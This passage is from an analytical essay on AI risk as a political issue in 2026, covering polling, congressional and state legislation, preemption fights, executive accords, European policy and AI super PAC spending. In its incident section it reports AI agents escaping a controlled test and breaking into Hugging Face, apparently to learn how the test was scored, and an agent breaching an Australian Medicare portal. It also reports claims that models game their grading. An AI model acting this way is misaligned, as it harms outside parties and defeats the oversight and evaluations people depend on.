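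Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Newcomers may have been hearing the arguments for the first time, or they may have been more inclined to give the answer the speaker plainly wanted.

This audience is a poor guide to the public. Its members had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and their median estimate before it began was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, along with the social pressure to agree. There was also no comparison group, and the second survey came right after the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

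Even a lasting change of this kind might not affect how people vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3. In the survey, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Voters who expected extinction but left AI out of their top two made up 25% of all respondents. They may not have really meant their answer about extinction, or they may have thought an election couldn't do anything about it. Either way, convincing people of the danger might do little to change how much AI matters to their vote.

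Another warning followed Coxon's in November, when Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI models with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This argument is more specific than those in most warnings. But a lecture on AI risk is neither sudden nor rare, and like the Harvard event, it mostly reaches people who chose to attend.

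### Whether the warnings are advertising

Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that says its product could end the world makes the product sound very powerful and can present itself as the responsible one. Some critics also suspect that companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, and State of AI reports that some people thought the timing too convenient.

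This explanation doesn't fit Coxon very well, though. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He therefore no longer stood to gain if Anthropic's value rose. State of AI adds that companies about to sell shares normally try hard to control what is said about them. Their bankers would probably not approve a statement from the head of alignment science that there was no plan.

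People with no AI company to promote have given similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk. Bengio, a university professor, signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely.

This is a good reply to the charge of promotion, but people can be sincere and wrong. Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of AI companies, takes roughly that view in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He dismisses the idea of extinction by 2030 and thinks the constant focus on it has made matters worse. He still defends Coxon against false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and the unsupported charge that he was a Democratic operative. The people giving these warnings are also not fully independent,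 since many of them trained together, worked together and read the same arguments. Their agreement is still evidence, but weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers.

### How quickly officials reacted

Members of Congress reacted to Coxon within two days. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that the response was broader than the response to earlier statements by AI company staff, and included lawmakers who rarely say much about AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee overseeing the Commerce Department, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, wanted a special session. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

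Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, but House Republican leaders, who controlled the timetable, gave no sign of treating it as pressing. The House had four working days left before the election. A senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, reports that President Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering.

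Coxon's warning probably sped up the bipartisan safety bill that three senators were negotiating that week, rather than prompting it, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that people close to the talks called Coxon's resignation the main motive for the bill. But one of the three senators, Majority Leader John Thune, told Reuters in July, weeks before Coxon resigned, that he had worked on it "for quite a while". The warning also didn't settle what the bill should contain. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the next week, but a day later *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported renewed disagreements.

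### When something actually happens

AI incidents should meet Birkland's conditions better than warnings do, because somebody suffers a loss and there is somebody to blame. The 2026 cases meet some of the conditions, but none clearly meets them all.

| Case | Sudden and rare? | Harm | Who it fell on | Who learned when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's resignation | Sudden, but one of several | None yet; a warning | Everyone, if he is right | Public and officials together |
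| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Unauthorized access | One company | Public only after the companies found out |
| Medicare portal breach | Yes | Minor direct effects | One Australian public service | Australian government about three months late |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Yes | None yet | Anyone relying on the affected encryption | US government first, public afterwards |

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a controlled test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew at first. That summer, OpenAI disclosed the incident and Anthropic disclosed a break-out by its own models, about a week apart. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their evaluations. In August, the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,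 reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", but Congress reacted less strongly than it did to Coxon. Within about two months of the attack, Senator Josh Hawley had called OpenAI's conduct "reckless", sent the company 16 questions and planned a subcommittee investigation. California sued OpenAI on November 16, four months after the attack. The state claims that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The first reaction may have been muted partly because the victim was a technology company most voters had never heard of, and people who vote on grocery prices would have trouble saying what they had lost.

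Still, the break-in was a specific act by one company's systems, so a state could take that company to court over it. Coxon's warning offered no basis for a lawsuit because he blamed the whole industry for a future danger, and lawmakers could answer it with a statement.

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The minor effects and the three-month delay made the breach far less sudden, which weakened its ability to draw attention. Even so, the breach involved a government service, and by November the government was planning tougher measures.

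Some of the official response to the cryptographic weaknesses came before the news. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they had told the US government first. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery. Telling officials first is the responsible way to handle a security flaw, but it removes much of the shock that gets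 the public's attention.

### How long the attention lasted

Twelve days after Coxon resigned, Reuters and Ipsos finished a poll of 1,277 American adults. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 69% had followed the news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. More than half (55%) thought slowing AI down would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad.

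Yet the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society had risen only from 36% in August to 39%. That was the highest figure since pollsters first asked the question in March, but the poll's margin of error is 3 points. If August's sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is roughly 4 points, so the increase could be chance.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Later in September, a Quinnipiac University poll found 73% concerned about a possible threat to human survival. That is about double the 36% YouGov found in 2024. I expect some of the gap is a real increase, but the questions differ too much to say how much. The comparison also can't show how much September's events added, since people were already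 uneasy before the summer. In May, 71% of Americans said in another YouGov poll that AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Polls show no sign of a lasting rise in AI's salience. Gallup (2026) asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem and lets them give several answers. From January to July, the category for advances in computers and technology never got above 1%. In early October, four weeks after Coxon's post, a record share of Americans named inflation as their top issue, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). By late October, the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). Polls like these could easily miss a rise from 1% to 2%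 for AI, but they would be unlikely to miss a surge.

The lasting effects of the summer and fall are easier to see in institutions. In September, House Democrats were already preparing a select committee on AI, with the power to compel testimony, in case they won the chamber. California's lawsuit will also continue on the court's schedule, whether or not the public is still following news about Hugging Face.

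## How AI risk gets onto the agendas of legislatures and governments

Politicians talk about AI more than they did a few years ago, but still rarely. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments for terms connected with AI, algorithms and automation. Matching speeches made up 1.06% of the total in 2023 and 1.70% in the first four months of 2026.

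Most of that rise came from speeches about work. Among speeches that matched the search terms, the share dealing with jobs, skills or the workplace rose from 18.0% to 33.8%, which took speeches about AI and work from about 0.2% of all speech to about 0.6%. Speeches on all other AI subjects, from deepfakes to extinction, grew only from about 0.9% to 1.1%. When politicians proposed a response to AI's effects on work, 55.2% of the proposals were to invest in AI or help people adopt it, and 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it. The search terms were deliberately broad, so some of these speeches have little to do with AI. The data end in April 2026, before that summer's incidents.

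*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, sorts 147 AI-related enactments by the US Congress from January 2020 to March 2025. Most come from annual defense bills, and the count includes measures only loosely related to AI, such as one that allows grants for Junior ROTC courses in a dozen subjects, including AI. Most of the enactments commission studies, fund research or bring people together, and very few place concrete requirements on AI systems. Security is the risk they address most often. Safety comes third, and covers topics ranging from protection against AI-enabled biological attacks to military systems that can operate without GPS.

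*What Washington Says About AGI*, an amateur project, tried to find out what every member of Congress thinks about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. One AI model searched for each member's public statements and another scored them. The project found roughly 20 members, from both parties, who took AGI seriously, and no substantial quotes about AI from 151 others. Most of those who scored highest for concern about existential risk were Democrats. The author admits that the method is weak. The scores are noisy, the author only spot-checked them, and what members say in public can differ from how they vote. Even if the search missed half of the members who take AGI seriously, the full group would be less than a tenth of Congress.

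### Whether politicians follow the public

Schiff's comparison of tweets from 2017 to 2019 suggests that public discussion of AI may lead Congress to discuss it more. In a week when the public tweeted about AI much more than usual (one standard deviation more), members of Congress posted about 22% more tweets on it, or 1.5 on top of a typical 6.7. When Congress tweeted more about AI, the public tweeted only about 2% more.

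The link held for tweets about AI's economic promise, at about 20%, but was not reliable for tweets about ethics. Schiff concludes that the public plays no special role in drawing Congress's attention to AI's social and ethical effects. This is awkward for the many governments, companies and nonprofits that say the public should have a particular voice on these effects.

The finding is weaker than it sounds, because Schiff's estimate for ethics was still 13%. Congress posted only about two such tweets a week, so an effect of that size is hard to tell from chance. The "public" also consisted of people who used the hashtag #AI, many of whom were presumably promoting AI. The trends over time are more convincing. Ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Something other than these members of the public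 was drawing Congress to the subject, most likely experts, advocacy groups and the press.

### The ways in

A representative who wants to regulate frontier models needs someone who understands them, but congressional offices pay far less than AI companies. Some expertise therefore comes through fellowships. TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for example, place people with technical or policy training in congressional offices and pay them with donations.

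In October 2023, Politico reported that much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics feared that this funding was steering Congress toward speculative catastrophes and toward licensing rules that large AI companies could comply with more easily than small ones. Horizon denied steering its fellows' policy work. The worry is reasonable, because whoever drafts the options strongly influences which one a busy member picks. It is hard to test, since an office that asks for an AI fellow is probably already interested in AI. But the laws Congress passed in those years show very little sign of any push by funders toward catastrophic risk.

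Members can also hold a hearing, which puts an issue on the record and in the news without requiring a vote. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models, but Congress never created a licensing system. Committees approved more modest AI bills the following year. In IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, Senator Maria Cantwell recalls that seven bills passed out of committee and then "got stuck in the lame duck", the session between an election and the new Congress.

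Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reports that a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz, kept AI bills out of must-pass legislation. Most of the bills had bipartisan and industry support, but Cruz saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's approach. One would have written the government's AI testing institute into law. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that bill's text returned in a bipartisan House draft two years later.

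Members of Congress try to attach proposals that couldn't pass alone to the annual defense bill, because it is the bill most likely to pass. For the 2027 bill, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for limits on military AI. The Congressional Record on GovInfo shows that senators from both parties, including Adam Schiff of California, filed an amendment on cooperation against AI security risks, though a filed amendment may not be adopted. This route favors proposals that resemble defense policy, which helps explain why security comes up so often in the 147 enactments.

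International summits mostly influence governments rather than legislators. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England stating that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their plans for managing severe risks. The promise was not legally binding, but a commitment is easier to write into law once companies have agreed to it.

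California began regulating catastrophic risk from AI in 2025, after its first attempt failed. It has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill about AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more, write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that violated these requirements.

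OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Newsom argued that it singled out models by their size and cost, though a smaller model could be just as dangerous in a risky setting. That is true, but developers know roughly what they will spend on a model before it exists, when nobody can yet know exactly what it will be able to do.

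Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which isn't much for the companies subject to its main duties, all of which have over $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

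The main change was from a duty to be careful to a duty to disclose. A company could have broken SB 1047 by releasing a model without taking enough care, whereas it breaks SB 53 if it publishes no plan, ignores its own plan or hides an incident. A company can stay within the law by following a weak plan, though its rivals, journalists and the attorney general can read it.

New York also weakened its proposed AI rules before enacting them, but did so within a single bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and cut the largest fine to $3 million. The act still gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents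 in California. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the Illinois legislature passed a similar transparency bill, SB 315, in 2026.

California has since revived some of what it dropped. LaCasse reports that Newsom signed two more bills in 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by January 2028, independent organizations that will assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Neither bill contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

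| Bill | What it would require of developers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Reasonable care, a safety plan, a shutdown ability, yearly audits | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | A public safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Newsom signed it |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Hochul signed a weaker version |
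| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Transparency duties like California's and New York's | The legislature passed it |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, 2026) | Nothing at once; the state designates risk assessors and registers auditors | Newsom signed both |

The companies also changed their positions. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in September 2026 it emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", LaCasse reports. It may have become more worried about its own models, which had broken into Hugging Face that July, or it may have preferred one federal law to a growing number of state ones, or both.

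### The fight over state laws

While states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington were trying to block those laws through preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same matter. In May 2025, the House Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). The moratorium was part of President Trump's tax-and-spending bill, which the House passed by one vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

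In the Senate, Cruz changed the moratorium so that states could have a share of a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they held off regulating AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* argues that conflicting state laws burden small companies and researchers, and that a single approach would help the US beat China. The Texas Tribune (2025) describes "a rare alliance" of Democrats and hardline Republicans against the idea. Many of the objectors cared more about children, musicians' voices and states' rights than about catastrophic risk. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on July 1.

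Within five months, Republicans were again trying to preempt state enforcement of AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports that they were circulating new language in November. House leaders considered attaching it to the defense bill but dropped the idea in early December.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He's right that an order alone can't do it, because preemption has to rest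 on the Constitution, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized. But an order can still pressure states to drop their laws by exposing them to lawsuits and the loss of federal money.

Lawsuits may have helped weaken Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which was mostly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act, and before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it with a milder law based on notices to the public. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law in May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center says it drops many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits weren't the only cause, since Polis had doubts about the original act from the day he signed it and the state had already delayed it.

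In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a three-year preemption of state laws in a draft bill called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, the draft offered the states' defenders federal rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the draft, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would let China get ahead (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*).

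DLA Piper's lawyers thought the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it worse than nothing as written because its preemption was so sweeping.

The pair introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI. The bill would also let the federal government restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at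 which the government would have to justify the order. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and no action since the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced.

On November 19, after the election, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep rules stricter than the federal ones. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, which ordinary preemption would override. The federal deadline would apply only in states with looser rules or none. Organizations ranging from Common Sense Media to the conservative Institute for Family Studies had asked the Senate for a floor in September, in a letter that ARI (2026) published.

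A federal floor, meaning a minimum standard that states can exceed, is simple to apply to deadlines. It is harder to apply when one law requires audits and another requires faster reports, because someone has to decide which protects people more. A floor would also leave companies with several sets of rules, which they wanted a federal law to end.

In a year and a half, the main proposal went from a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them, to a federal minimum that states could exceed. Support for the freeze was almost entirely Republican, while the sponsors of the federal minimum were evenly split between the parties. By the end of November 2026, no federal statute had preempted state AI laws. The president's task force was still in place, and the Federal Trade Commission was considering a policy statement under which federal law would override parts of laws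 like Colorado's original act.

### What the White House did instead

For months, Trump administration officials dismissed the national security risks of AI. Bullock dates a change in their attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. In early June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of companies' new models.

The public knows little about how those reviews work. LaCasse reports that in August the White House shared an outline of its review framework with a few technology companies but didn't publish it. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get it. Some secrecy makes sense, because a public list of tests for bioweapons or hacking would help people who want to pass the tests or misuse the results. But outsiders can't tell whether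 the government has ever asked a company to delay a model, or what it would do if the company refused.

On September 29, 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The Accord got its first deadlines on December 3, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

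Outside audits were among the provisions of SB 1047 that companies fought. Six of the largest companies have now accepted them nationwide, years before California has to have its register of auditors. This is progress if the auditors get proper access and can publish unfavorable findings, but a voluntary commitment gives them no right to either. In a letter published two weeks before the Accord, ARI argued that voluntary agreements "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and that audits should be mandatory.

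Executive action is easy to undo. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

### Europe and Britain

In 2026 the EU postponed part of its AI Act. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets a loan, were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27 moved them to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028. Officials said companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. Critics thought the EU was giving in to industry.

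The same amendment added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people, which has applied since December 2, 2026. Lawmakers seem able to act quickly when the harm is easy to picture and almost nobody will defend the product. The delay matters more for bias than for AI safety, because the AI Act's separate duties for makers of the most capable general models began in August 2025.

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit but has no general AI law. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won a large majority in 2024, but it hasn't introduced a bill. In a speech on November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He plans to pursue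 it while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. A parliamentary committee called for a British bill in September, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come first.

There is a good argument for that order, because the leading AI companies are mostly American and a strict British law might just lead them to release their models elsewhere first. But waiting for twenty governments to agree is also a convenient way to avoid a difficult bill. Britain is a useful comparison with the US because a government with a Commons majority can usually pass what it wants, so gridlock can't explain why Britain has no AI law.

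### Whether attention produces laws

In 2023 and 2024, members of Congress introduced 365 AI-related bills, of which four passed. That is about 1%, which is normal for Congress, since it passes only one or two percent of bills on any subject. The count also leaves out provisions that members added to larger bills, which is how a Congress that passed so few AI bills could still produce many of ETO's 147 enactments. State legislatures pass a larger share of their AI bills. In 2025 they considered more than 1,000 and adopted about 100 measures, though many of these were about deepfakes, government use of AI or further study.

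In California, more attention to AI risk has not always led to more law. SB 1047 was the most famous AI bill in the country, with film stars and Nobel laureates arguing over it, and it failed. SB 53 passed with much less public argument because Wiener had removed what the governor and most of the companies objected to. The auditing bills had been around since 2025, so the incidents of summer 2026 may have helped them along but did not prompt them. The legislature also finished its session on August 31, 2026, before Coxon resigned.

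Attention can also stop a law. The moratorium on state AI laws passed the House when few members had noticed it, but the Senate rejected it 99–1 after it came to the attention of governors, parents' groups and musicians.

By September 2026, Congress was probably paying more attention to AI than ever before. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were still negotiating another. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This was close to the central idea of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.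 Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would have let the government block a model's release and would have overridden state AI laws.

Thune, who decided what the Senate voted on, said that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me", but Trump saw no role for Congress (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Some House Democrats asked the speaker to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

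By September 29, the day Trump signed the Accord, the talks had stopped. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that Cruz and Klobuchar agreed there would be no committee action before the election, and that Cruz said the two sides still had no deal on the text.

Senator Mark Warner tried to pass his own AI safety bill that week, but a Republican objection blocked it. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that two of his other bills passed the Senate, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency. Hardly anyone was following those two bills or had a reason to object to them. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity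 costs.

A few weeks of attention were unlikely to produce a major law, so the failure proves less than it might seem to. Even after the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress took more than a year to pass one. In September, almost everyone agreed that something should be done, but that agreement didn't settle whether states would keep their laws or who could stop a release.

The next Congress will be more willing to regulate AI. Democrats will hold both chambers from January, according to the Lawfare article *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), but Trump can veto what they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so until January 2029 any federal AI law will need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes that the possibility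 of a veto will force Democrats to settle for light rules.

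## What campaign money does to the issue

While Congress argued over AI rules in 2026, people with a stake in those rules spent money to influence who would sit in the next Congress. Much of it went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

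Money can raise the weight that voters put on AI, which is what a group hopes to do when it runs ads about AI. But a group can also help elect someone who shares its view of AI by running ads about grocery prices, without voters thinking about AI at all. Suppose Ruth wants testing rules for AI, and she sees an ad praising a candidate's plan to lower prices, paid for by donors who oppose those rules. She votes for the candidate, with her weight on AI still at 0.1, and the candidate then votes against the rules, as the donors wanted.

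Donors can also deter candidates from taking up AI by spending heavily against one who does, or encourage politicians to take their side by rewarding those who already have. The biggest attack of 2026 cost about $8.1 million, so a $100 million fund could pay for only about twelve like it, but hundreds of candidates could worry about being a target. Deterrence is hard to observe because candidates rarely announce that they have decided to keep quiet about AI.

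### Who was spending

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* lists the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its backers. Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) cites election filings showing that the network has received $125 million from Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) gives a higher figure of over $140 million by April, but the network announced that total itself and included affiliated groups.

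Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a spokesperson for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 punishing candidates who wanted strict crypto rules and supporting friendly ones in both parties. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that AI donors are closely copying this model, and estimates that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups by late September.

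Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. It wants stronger safeguards and, like Leading the Future, has one super PAC for each party. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, has put about $24 million into those super PACs. The nonprofit doesn't have to disclose its donors, but Anthropic has said it gave the group $40 million.

Tomorrow Together is a smaller, Democratic group that backs candidates who favor regulating AI and data centers. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the group spent $2.5 million on ads against two Republican senators, then announced another $4 million against four House Republicans.

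### What the ads talked about

The two biggest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, exist to influence AI policy, but their ads mostly avoided the subject. Koltai's investigation covered more than 300 online video ad campaigns. In Utah, Think Big told voters that Ben McAdams, a Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future paid for both ads. Public First's super PACs did much the same in Texas, supporting a Democrat and a Republican with opposite messages about Trump, and none of these four ads mentioned AI.

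*In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together's House ads on AI attacked Republicans in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan for voting in 2025 for the budget bill that contained the moratorium on state AI laws. Polls the group had commissioned in the four districts found that voters worried more about blocking state rules than about data center controversies. The group isn't a neutral source, but it trusted the result enough to commit $4 million to the ads.

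Another group, Guardrails Alliance, also ran ads about candidates' positions on AI and backed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan. According to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026), El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election and wanted to ban superintelligence. But even he tied AI to jobs and affordability, which voters already cared about.

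### What the money bought

The most expensive AI fight of the year changed little because the top two candidates both supported AI safety rules. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same act and wanted a moratorium on data centers.

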